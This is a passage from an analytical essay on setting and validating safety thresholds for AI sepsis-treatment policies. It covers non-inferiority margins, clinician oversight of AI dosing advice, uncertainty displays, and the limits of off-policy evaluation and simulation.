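No trial can prove that two death rates are exactly equal. To show that a policy is as good as current care, its developer has to choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the amount by which the policy may be worse and still pass. If the margin is Δ, the trial must show, at the required confidence:

> death rate under the policy − death rate under current care < Δ

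Suppose 2,000 patients are treated under the policy, another 2,000 receive current care, and 30% die in each group. The upper 95% bound on the difference in death rates is 1.645 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/2,000), or 2.4 percentage points. The policy passes if the margin is 3 points but fails if it is 2. With a margin of 1 point, each group would need about 11,400 patients for the policy to pass at the same death rates.

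With a margin of 3 percentage points, a policy that passes could still cause nearly 30 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The margin has to be smaller than the benefit of current care over no treatment. If current care lowers mortality from 36% to 30%, a policy no better than leaving patients untreated could pass with a margin of 6 points. Trial designers often require the new treatment to keep at least half of the known benefit, which here limits the margin to 3 points. For sepsis, nobody could ethically run a trial to measure mortality without treatment, so that figure would be a guess.

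Patients should also get something in return for the extra risk, such as the cancer device's milder side effects. If a sepsis policy offers only convenience to the hospital, any allowance for extra deaths is hard to justify, and the developer should have to show that the policy saves lives. Allowances can also add up over repeated comparisons. If each new policy's mortality only has to be within 3 points of the previous one's, three generations could raise mortality by almost 9 points even though each passed its test.

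Even a policy that exactly matches average care can harm a group of patients. Suppose 20% of patients have heart failure, which makes extra fluid more dangerous.

| Patients | Share | Mortality under current care | Mortality under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without heart failure | 80% | 25% | 22% |
| With heart failure | 20% | 50% | 62% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The overall death rates are identical, so the policy could pass a non-inferiority test with a suitable margin even though 12 more of every 100 patients with heart failure die under it. A developer can prevent this by setting a margin for each important group, but the trial must then be much larger. In a trial with 2,000 patients in each arm, only 400 in each arm would have heart failure. Even if half of them died in both arms, the upper confidence bound on the difference would be 5.8 points, which exceeds a 3-point margin.

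The FDA's discussion paper proposes, among other tests, measuring performance across demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A sepsis treatment policy would also need testing across groups based on illness, such as patients with heart or kidney failure.

### Acceptance criteria with no derivation

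An *acceptance criterion* is the result a device must reach to pass a test, fixed before the test is run. According to Innolitics, the discussion paper calls for such criteria, scoring rules based on guidelines or validated by experts, and assessors independent of the developer. These safeguards make it harder to adjust the pass mark or the scoring after seeing the results, but they don't determine what the pass mark should be.

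Developers are supposed to derive acceptance criteria from *design inputs*, the written requirements that a device has to meet. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that FDA acknowledges how much the outputs of generative AI vary but never discusses how to write design inputs for it. In Lenz's view, that question should arguably come before any discussion of risk and testing methods.

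The paper's risk grid doesn't set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. One axis shows how independently the software acts, and the other shows how serious the consequences of an error could be. Lenz likens the two axes to probability and severity in ISO 14971. A developer can use the grid to establish that autonomous vasopressor dosing needs strong evidence, but not to decide whether that evidence should rule out a hazard rate of 10%, 2% or 0.1%.

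Comparing a device with the median clinician gives the developer a level to aim for, but the developer still has to choose a margin and decide which errors count most. FDA might reasonably reply that no single rule could cover every generative AI device, and that it published the paper to gather suggestions. It could still require developers to show how they got from a list of harms to a pass mark, including the weights they gave to harm and benefit. Reviewers could then challenge those weights.

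### Dividing the authority

The FDA itself set the limits for glucose monitors. A limit set by the regulator holds competing manufacturers to the same standard and spares patients from depending on a company's view of how much harm is acceptable. Innolitics, whose business is helping companies through FDA review, sees appeal in a related idea, a common exam that would let reviewers compare products' scores. But a shared test doesn't require a shared pass mark. Wynants and colleagues give the best argument against a shared pass mark, which is that usually no single threshold suits every clinical setting. Expert bodies also disagree about thresholds within one country. In 2013, two American cardiology organisations lowered the thresholds for preventing cardiovascular disease, and a US government-backed task force later raised them.

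ISO 14971 gives the decision to the developer, subject to the law and to review. The developer knows how the software works, which failures are likely and what it would cost to prevent them. But it also profits from a loose limit, which is a serious objection even if everyone involved is honest. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering whether independent organisations could run some tests and maintain the data for them. Independent testing would make the measured harm rate more trustworthy, but the developer could still choose the maximum acceptable rate.

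Disclosure is another partial remedy. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to test AI tools on cases that involve value judgements and put the results on a label. A label could show, for instance, that a tool usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients.

Hospitals and clinicians know things that a regulator or developer can't build into a single threshold, such as who is on duty and how long patients wait for a specialist. Wynants and colleagues argue for thresholds that reflect this context, and ISO's standard excludes decisions about using a device in a particular procedure. Cost can matter too. In *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, an eye researcher gives the example of patients who can't afford $60 a month for drops. But under local control, similar patients may get different protection for no good reason. Doctors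 already seem to act on different thresholds, and *The threshold model revisited* suggests that this partly explains why medical practice varies so much.

The argument for letting patients decide is that they bear the harm. Wynants and colleagues note that physicians and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and say that patients' views ultimately matter more. When there is time to talk, they favour showing patients a calibrated risk so that patients can set their own thresholds. This could work for someone choosing the glucose target on an insulin pump, but not for a sedated patient whose treatment is reconsidered every four hours. A limit on harm across a whole hospital also can't follow each patient's wishes.

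These claims conflict less if different parties set the safety margin and the trust margin. The regulator is best placed to set the safety margin for the clearest hazards, along with the confidence level, using preference studies to weigh harm against benefit. The developer would propose which hazards to include and produce the evidence. The hospital could set the trust margin to suit its staff. Patients or their families could refuse to have the software involved, or state in advance which risks they most want to avoid.

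Handing over more cases to clinicians reduces the number of hazardous doses the software recommends, but it doesn't protect patients if the clinicians make the same mistakes. The regulator should therefore restrict the hospital's freedom by also counting hazardous treatment in the cases handed over toward its limit.

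## Do clinicians use uncertainty thresholds well?

How a hospital's trust margin affects patients depends on how staff use it. Software can apply the margin in three ways. It can show an uncertainty score with every recommended dose and let the clinician decide how much the score matters. It can withhold the recommendation when the score passes the threshold. Or it can let clinicians change the threshold themselves, for example so that fewer cases come to them at night.

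A displayed score gives the clinician the most information but also the most work. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that theory does not settle how a person should best use a set of options, even one with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose the screen lists three vasopressor doses, and such lists contain the right dose nine times in ten. A doctor could pick the middle dose, use judgement to choose from the list, or treat the list's length as a reason to call a colleague.

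In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Withholding the dose when the model is too uncertain addresses that complaint. An adjustable threshold suits local conditions, but a tired team could loosen it just to stop the interruptions, so the hospital would need to limit how far staff can adjust it and log each change.

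### What a stricter threshold costs

*Coverage* is the share of cases for which the software shows a recommendation. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the doses still shown. In the invented example below, a policy makes 1,000 dosing decisions, 60 of them hazardous. Clinicians follow every dose the software shows and choose the dose themselves in the other cases.

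| Threshold | Doses shown | Hazardous doses shown | Cases handed over | Clinicians' hazardous choices in those cases | Total hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 950 | 48 (5.1%) | 50 | 10 (20%) | 58 |
| Medium | 800 | 24 (3.0%) | 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 49 |
| Strict | 500 | 5 (1.0%) | 500 | 49 (9.8%) | 54 |

The medium threshold is safest for patients, although the strict one looks best if the developer reports only the errors among displayed doses. Moving from medium to strict hands another 300 cases to clinicians, who make 24 hazardous choices in them, whereas the policy would have made 19. The developer can't find the best threshold without knowing how well clinicians do on the cases they receive.

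Those cases tend to be the hardest, so the clinicians' error rate in the table is highest at the loose threshold. In Nanayakkara and colleagues' sepsis example, the policy's uncertainty rose as the patient's condition worsened.

The extra work can also be heavy. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which doctors took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. At that pace, the three thresholds would require 4.5, 18 and 45 hours of assessment per 1,000 decisions. A 20-bed unit with a decision every four hours for each patient reaches 1,000 decisions in just over eight days, so the strict threshold would take more than five hours of a doctor's time each day. Some of those assessments would happen anyway, but several may be needed at once if patients deteriorate at the same time.

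Clinicians can also defer to an AI when they are uncertain. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compares ways of combining radiologists with an AI, using the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how reliably a reader ranks patients with disease above those without. Radiologists scored 83.0 out of 100 unaided and 84.0 when they saw the AI's readings. The score was 84.3 when the AI's opinion replaced theirs only in cases they found uncertain. The gains were small, but using the AI this way adds no cases to the radiologists' workload.

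### How the AI Clinician changed prescribing

The AI Clinician's developers have tested how doctors respond to its advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each on a computer. Each doctor saw some patients with no advice, some with the doses other doctors had chosen, some with the AI Clinician's dose, and some with that dose and an explanation of which patient data had influenced it most.

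| Added information | Average change in fluid (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to the doses doctors chose for the same patients without advice. Both AI conditions had a statistically significant effect, but other doctors' doses did not. A change of 90 mL an hour adds up to 360 mL over four hours, which is enough to matter to a patient who tolerates fluid badly.

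The explanation did not measurably add to the dose's influence on doctors. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness didn't predict how closely they followed the advice. Some said the factors listed made no physiological sense.

The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors but not the quality of their decisions, because nobody knew the right doses. It also didn't test a trust margin, because the doctors saw a single suggested dose with no range or confidence score. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that doctors might have followed the advice more closely if they had seen how certain it was.

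### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

A later experiment, reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), tested whether doctors would stop bad AI advice. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, prescribed both drugs for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation and then prescribed again. Doctors also had to say whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

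The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, so the experiment tested the doctors and not the AI Clinician. Of the 228 recommendations, 152 were safe and 76 were unsafe, with extreme underdoses or overdoses. One was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but this includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the recommendation. Festor and colleagues assume that the senior doctor would probably have rejected it. That is plausible during the day in a teaching hospital, but less so when the senior doctor is at home.

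Doctors asked for a second opinion in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Junior doctors asked more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%). A trust margin that sends cases to a junior doctor may therefore pass much of the work on to a senior one.

Unsafe advice may also have influenced doctors who rejected it. Doctors changed their vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 µg per kg per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. Much of this difference reflects how extreme the unsafe doses were. The influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly when measured as a fraction of the gap between a doctor's first dose and the recommended one.

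The nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to talk each doctor out of their decision in one of the unsafe cases. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it.

The 19 doctors whose eye movements were tracked looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. They did not look significantly more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. One of these explanations showed how much better the policy rated its chosen dose than the alternatives, which is close to an uncertainty display. The doctors also did not go back to the chart or monitor more often, so they seem to have judged the dose mainly by comparing it with what they already had in mind.

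### Does showing uncertainty improve decisions?

In the most informative trial of displayed uncertainty, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked whether photographs of filled pill bottles matched the prescribed drug. Each did 100 checks alone and 100 with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting the bottle. For half of the pharmacists, the AI also displayed a chart of 50 predicted probabilities, which were spread out when the model was unsure. The researchers chose cases so that the advice was wrong in 18 of the 100 checks with the AI, far more often than usual for the model.

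Overall, pharmacists were right in 93.1% of checks with the uncertainty chart and 94.2% without it, compared with 91.3% when they worked alone. The chart therefore did not raise total accuracy, but it changed the kind of error. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Error | AI advice only | AI advice with uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a wrong drug (360 checks) | 34 | 18 |
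| Rejected a right drug (1,140 checks) | 52 | 86 |
| All errors (1,500 checks) | 86 | 104 |

Pharmacists with the chart approved 16 fewer wrong drugs but rejected 34 more right ones, or about two needless rejections for each wrong approval avoided. The chart is therefore worth using if giving a patient the wrong drug is more than about twice as bad as checking a bottle again. However, each group had only 15 pharmacists, so the difference could partly reflect how cautious they were as individuals.

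Lester and colleagues emphasise that the chart helped protect against errors when the AI approved a wrong drug. In those cases, pharmacists made the right decision 83.3% of the time with the chart and 76.7% without it. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the difference is between 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. Most of the benefit came from more pharmacists agreeing with the AI when it correctly rejected a bottle.

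*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same experiment, the chart raised pharmacists' trust by the end of the session (p = 0.04). That p-value matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.07. More usefully, when the AI approved a wrong drug, trust fell more sharply with the chart than without it.

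Other studies give little reason to think that higher trust means better decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed nine physicians an AI's outlines of infected areas on MRI scans, with and without a map of its uncertainty. The map raised average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and shortened review time. But the researchers had deliberately included many poor outlines and did not measure whether the physicians' decisions improved. The average also can't show whether the map raised trust in good outlines and lowered it in poor ones, as it should.

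Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested 28 clinicians on breast ultrasound images with an AI that was about 80% accurate. Confidence scores below 90% made clinicians trust and agree with the AI less and take longer, but did not make them significantly more accurate. With higher scores, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with no score, which the researchers attribute to overreliance on the AI. The evidence for overreliance is weak, because everyone saw the conditions in the same order and the increase in trust at high confidence was not significant.

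Uncertainty scores also don't help clinicians catch errors that the model makes with confidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw predictions about blood cells together with uncertainty scores. The researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty, and the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Low scores can also reduce scrutiny. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues observed that radiation oncologists who saw uncertainty maps were less likely to edit the regions marked as certain. This saves time if the map is right, but makes confident errors harder to catch.

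### Reliability targets and the Gray Zone

A hospital can instead decide in advance which outputs are reliable enough to use. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems*, developed a method for this at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Their Safety-Aware ROC framework (SA-ROC) applies to software that gives each patient a risk score for one disease. Clinicians set two targets. The first, α⁺, is the lowest acceptable *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. The second, α⁻, is the lowest acceptable *negative predictive value* (NPV), the share of negative results that are correct. The framework then searches local records for two cut-offs:

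> rule-in zone: scores at or above the lowest t for which PPV(score ≥ t) ≥ α⁺
>
> rule-out zone: scores below the highest t for which NPV(score < t) ≥ α⁻

Scores outside both zones form the *Gray Zone*, and a clinician must review those cases. The software may act alone in the other two zones. Raising either target usually makes the Gray Zone larger, and a hospital can see how much review work a stricter policy would create before adopting it.

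Kim and colleagues compared two FDA-authorised mammography programs on 1,000 cases. The first had the better AUC, 0.928 against 0.882. But when the researchers set both targets at 100%, the first could rule out only 167 cases, while the second could rule out 290. A hospital that wanted software to clear the safest scans without a radiologist would have done better with the second program, despite its lower AUC.

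Radiologists also struggled with cases in the Gray Zone, so having them review those cases does not guarantee a right answer. Their accuracy was lowest in the rule-out zone, where they often flagged healthy women as suspicious.

The targets are weaker than they look because they apply to the observed rate, with no confidence level. Even with a cut-off fixed in advance, finding no cancers among 290 cases would leave an upper 95% bound of about 1% on the rate of missed cancers. Choosing the cut-off from the same cases raises the true bound. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) addresses this by testing whether there is enough evidence for a limit on severe errors. The evidence supported an overall limit of 5% for two of its three sets of medical images. It did not support a 1% limit for any of them, because there were too few severe cases to establish that limit even with no errors.

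The targets also apply to a zone as a whole. If 900 cases in the rule-in zone are 98% reliable and the 100 nearest the cut-off are only 70% reliable, the zone still meets a 95% target. Both predictive values also depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a rule-out zone contains 30% of healthy patients and 1% of sick ones. Its NPV is 99.6% where 10% of patients are sick, but 97.8% where 40% are.

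Treatment sequences would require larger changes because there is no agreed right answer for a sepsis dose. A hospital would have to replace PPV and NPV with a measure it can check, such as the share of displayed doses that meet no agreed definition of a hazard.

The target would also have to cover the whole course of treatment. If each dose has a 99% chance of being hazard-free and the errors are independent, a patient given twenty doses has only an 82% chance of avoiding every hazard. Each dose also changes the patient's next state, so the mix of cases in each zone depends on earlier decisions.

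In sepsis, handing over to a clinician is a treatment decision, because a vasopressor infusion keeps running at some rate until the doctor arrives, whereas a scan can wait for a radiologist. The policy's estimate of a dose's value usually assumes that the policy will choose every later dose, which is false if a clinician takes over two hours later. A deferral method for sepsis would need to estimate what happens when control passes to a clinician and perhaps back again.

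Kim and colleagues have not yet tested how clinicians behave when software labels a case as safe. To reduce overreliance, they suggest hiding the label until the clinician asks for it, delaying it, or requiring a provisional diagnosis first. In the simulated ward, doctors prescribed their own doses before they saw the AI's, so the 83% found there may be higher than a hospital would get if doctors didn't prescribe first.

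### Is the clinician a safety margin?

Developers and regulators often treat a clinician's final decision as protection against bad advice. The first section's example assumed that clinicians catch nine out of ten hazardous recommendations, so a 2% rate of hazardous recommendations leads to a 0.2% rate of hazardous treatment. If clinicians catch 83%, as in the simulation, the rate of hazardous treatment would be 0.34%. The confidence interval for that catch rate runs from 75% to 91%, so a cautious developer would assume 75%, which gives a hazardous treatment rate of 0.5%.

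Even 75% may be too optimistic for a real unit. The doctors in the simulation had no time pressure, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the researchers had chosen doses that most specialists would consider inappropriate. Real hazards may be much rarer and less obvious. Some also match clinicians' own habits, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, so clinicians may see nothing wrong when software recommends the same.

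Evidence from other fields varies widely. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong.

Rejecting advice doesn't always protect patients either. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments. AI support corrected 384 initial errors, but 46 correct diagnoses became wrong. In the 104 cases where clinicians rejected a recommendation that differed from their own diagnosis, their final answer was right only 31.7% of the time. The simulation's figures imply a similar problem. If 20 of 1,000 recommendations were hazardous, doctors who stopped 83% of the hazardous ones and 29% of the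 rest would stop about 17 hazardous doses and 284 sound ones, losing much of the benefit of a good policy.

A trust margin can make clinicians check less carefully. At the medium threshold in the invented table, the software shows 24 hazardous doses. If clinicians catch 83% of them, about 4 reach patients. If clinicians relax because the software has already removed the uncertain cases, and catch only half, 12 reach patients. That is more than the roughly 10 of the original 60 that would get through with no trust margin and an 83% catch rate.

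A developer who wants to count the clinician's check as a safeguard should measure it with the final screen, the intended staff and realistic workloads. To show with 95% confidence that clinicians catch at least 90% of hazardous doses, they would have to catch all 29 in 29 independent trials. If only 2% of recommendations were hazardous, it would take about 1,450 recommendations to produce 29 hazardous doses. Simulation can supply these cases much faster and without risk to patients, but the hazardous doses need to be as rare and as hard to spot as they would be on the ward.

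## Can a threshold be validated before the policy treats patients?

A developer can check some limits without treating anyone. For a limit on hazardous recommendations, the developer can run the policy on recorded patients and count how often it recommends a dose defined as hazardous, as Festor and colleagues did with the AI Clinician. The count requires only each patient's condition and the recommended dose, not outcomes. It is imperfect because the recorded patients reached each condition under clinicians' care. If the policy had withheld fluid that clinicians gave at eight o'clock, the patient might have been sicker at noon than the record shows.

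A limit on deaths is much harder to check in advance, as is a claim that the policy does no more harm than current care. Both depend on what would have happened to patients under different treatment.

### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a policy would perform from records of patients treated under another one. The usual method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen:

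> estimated value = (1/N) × Σ wₙRₙ
>
> wₙ = the product, over all of patient n's decisions, of (policy's probability of the recorded treatment) / (clinicians' probability of it)

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is patient n's return. If the policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, that dose has probability 1 and every other dose has probability 0. A patient's whole record therefore gets a weight of zero if even one recorded dose differs from the policy's recommendation.

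Suppose a policy matches recorded care half the time at each of ten steps. The chance that it matches at all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 20 of 20,000 records can be used to evaluate it. If 14 of those 20 patients survived, the estimated death rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. That range is too wide to show whether the policy is much better or much worse than current care. With 13 steps, only two or three records would remain.

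Real policies do about as badly. Gottesman and colleagues tested a sepsis policy on 3,855 patients and found that only 25 had a weight above zero. Those 25 also had unusually short records, averaging 3.7 intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose clinicians' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

When weights are uneven rather than zero, researchers report an *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision. The language-model policy in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* had an effective sample size of 1.9 out of 500, with a single patient carrying about two-thirds of the total weight.

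The method can also favour an obviously bad policy. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, a policy of never treating anyone appeared to do best. Only patients who had needed neither fluid nor vasopressors had records that matched it throughout, and few of them died. Nanayakkara and colleagues left out off-policy evaluation partly for this reason. They also point out that researchers have to estimate the clinicians' probabilities in the formula. If each estimate is 10% too low, the weight after ten steps is almost three times what it should be.

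Sun and Tang kept more records in the estimate by *softening* the policy. The softened policy gives the recommended dose with probability 1 − ε and otherwise copies clinicians. Each mismatch between the recorded and recommended doses multiplies a record's weight by ε instead of zero, so with ε = 0.1, two mismatches leave 1% of the weight. This makes the estimate more stable, but it applies to a policy that sometimes departs from the recommended dose.

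The main alternative, *fitted Q-evaluation*, trains a model to predict the return from following the policy:

> Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

The value of treatment a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of following policy π from the next state, s′. Estimating value this way uses every recorded step, including those where clinicians chose a different treatment from the policy's. However, the estimates for doses that clinicians seldom gave are guesses, and the method has no weights to show which estimates these are.

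### When treatment only looks effective

More records reduce chance error but not hidden confounding. In the AI Clinician's data, some patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably receiving end-of-life care. Suppose 1,000 patients have low blood pressure, and 100 of them are dying and receive no vasopressor. Doctors give the drug to half of the other 900, and 20% of the patients in each half die. The death rate is then 20% among all treated patients and about 35% among all untreated patients, even though the drug has no effect on survival.

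| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Untreated, not receiving end-of-life care | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| Untreated, receiving end-of-life care | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| All untreated | 550 | 190 | 35% |

If the records don't identify end-of-life care, vasopressors seem to cut mortality from 35% to 20%, although they save nobody. A sample of 100,000 patients would show the same false benefit with a narrower confidence interval.

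The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, an appraisal of a policy for deciding when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock, suggests that reinforcement learning can better avoid confounding because it combines measurements flexibly over time. That may help with factors in the records, but it can't account for a doctor's unrecorded reason for withholding treatment.

The reward can introduce a similar error. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies for choosing drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke, using records of 44,894 patients in South Korea. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later. When it also included a penalty for early deterioration, fitted Q-evaluation gave the policy an advantage of 0.0101 over physicians (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcomes from pre-treatment information and rewarded the policy only for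 the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

The original reward had partly measured how ill patients were on arrival. A standard sensitivity check missed this because it tests for unrecorded influences on treatment and outcome, not for flaws in the reward. Rhee's correction may also remove some real benefit, up to 27% on a cautious estimate. But even the uncorrected advantage was only about 6% of the smallest difference that matters clinically.

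### What does a value of 99.5 mean?

Festor and colleagues estimated a value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the version retrained to avoid four hazards, and about 0 for clinicians. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) describes the original reward as 100 for survival and −100 for death. Without discounting, a policy with death rate m has a value of 100 × (1 − 2m), so 99.5 would mean that one in 400 patients died, and 0 would mean that half died.

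Neither estimate implies a believable death rate. In Gottesman and colleagues' cohort, from the same database, 21% of patients died, which corresponds to a value of 58. Discounting makes 99.5 even harder to explain, since it lowers the highest possible value. The estimates may still rank the policies correctly, but the gap between them is not a reliable measure of lives saved.

The drop from 99.5 to 90 is also hard to interpret. The retrained policy loses 30 points for each hazardous decision, so about one such decision for every three patients would account for the whole drop, even if survival did not change.

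The interval around 99.5 also ran from 99.5 to 99.5 after 2,000 rounds of resampling. Resampling draws only from the patients on record, so it can't measure uncertainty about treatments they never received.

Selecting the best of many policies inflates the estimate of its value further. According to the 2021 paper, the AI Clinician's developers repeated training 500 times with different splits of the data and kept the policy that scored best on its test set. If 500 equally good policies had independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would be about 15 points too high. Developers can avoid this by re-estimating the chosen policy's value on patients whose data were not used to choose it.

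The evaluation measure and the way researchers set up the decision problem can change which policy seems best. Luo and colleagues (2024) found this in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*. Random treatment sometimes scored better than the learned policies.

Rhee proposes six checks before anyone treats a positive estimate as a benefit to patients:

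1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and don't rely on the policy's own training estimates if they are at least twice as high.
2. Rely on importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients.
3. Test how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result.
4. Remove the patient's initial severity from the reward and repeat the evaluation.
5. Compare the result with methods that don't use reinforcement learning.
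6. Check whether the result is stable across groups of patients.

The second check alone would exclude the importance-sampling estimates for the language-model policy (0.4%) and Gottesman and colleagues' policy (0.6%). Rhee derived the checklist from one stroke registry, so its cut-offs are provisional. Passing all six checks would provide good evidence that a policy is beneficial, but it would not prove a limit on harm.

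### A 78% fall in estimated mortality

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimated mortality of 1.38% for its sepsis policy, compared with 6.32% for standard care, a reduction of 78%. The study used records of 18,923 intensive care stays and added a "guardian", a constraint that keeps the policy close to conditions and treatments in the data.

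The deaths behind the 1.38% were simulated. The simulator starts with a real patient's condition, lets the policy choose a dose, and predicts the patient's next condition from similar cases in the records. It repeats this until the simulated patient dies or the time runs out. The researchers had also trained the policy in a simulator of this kind. If similar-looking patients did well on low doses for a reason missing from the records, the simulator could overestimate how well low doses work. The policy could learn to exploit that error, and the evaluation would then give it a better score for doing so.

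The simulation also covers only a few days, which helps explain why 6.32% is so far below the 90-day mortality of 21% in Gottesman and colleagues' cohort. The reported margin of 0.48 percentage points reflects differences between five training runs, not uncertainty about real patients.

Importance sampling could hardly check the result, because the policy agreed with clinicians on about 55% of decisions. Over twenty decisions, probably none of the 18,923 stays would match the policy on every one.

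Without the guardian, the same algorithm moved so far from the data that the researchers gave no mortality estimate. The guardian kept the algorithm among familiar patients and doses, where the simulator is most reliable. That is a good reason to test the policy further, but a regulator could not use 1.38% as an upper limit on deaths or 78% as an expected benefit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a developer could observe the harm directly and saw none. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

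> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if no events occur in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 cases without an event, and more if any event occurs.

| Events observed | 95% upper bound | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
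| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The developer has to choose the row in advance, because adding cases after each failure until the policy passes would give a bad policy repeated chances.

A policy that is safer than the limit can still fail the test. If its true event rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of showing no events in 30,000 cases. To have a 74% chance of passing, a policy needs a true rate of 1 in 100,000, about a tenth of the limit.

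If each sepsis patient counts as one case and none of the 19,275 in Gottesman and colleagues' whole cohort had suffered the harm, the bound would be about 1 in 6,400. It would apply to harm under the clinicians who treated those patients, not under the policy.

### What simulators add

A simulator can produce 30,000 cases in an afternoon, and testing a dangerous policy on them harms no patients. It also shows the true result of every choice, so researchers can check whether their evaluation methods work. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) used a simulator to examine resampling, which sorts irregular records into fixed intervals, such as the four-hour steps of the AI Clinician. They also reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in health care and found that 43 had resampled their data.

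One study began with real intensive care records of insulin infusions. When glucose was high, clinicians typically raised the insulin rate about 14 minutes later. A common way of preparing such data pairs each treatment with measurements from the previous interval. Suppose the interval runs from 12:00 to 16:00, and a nurse measures high glucose at 14:10 and raises the insulin at 14:24. In the processed data, the insulin increase follows the morning's readings, and the high glucose appears to come after it. Even with one-hour intervals, the order was reversed for over 70% of the pairs of high glucose readings and the insulin increases they prompted.

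Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes: 18 for training, six for tuning and six for the final test. A trained controller stood in for the clinician, changing the insulin rate at random intervals between ten minutes and two hours. The researchers chose an imperfect version of the controller to leave room for improvement. They trained three learning algorithms on the resulting records, either with the natural timing or after resampling, and repeated the training 50 times for each combination.

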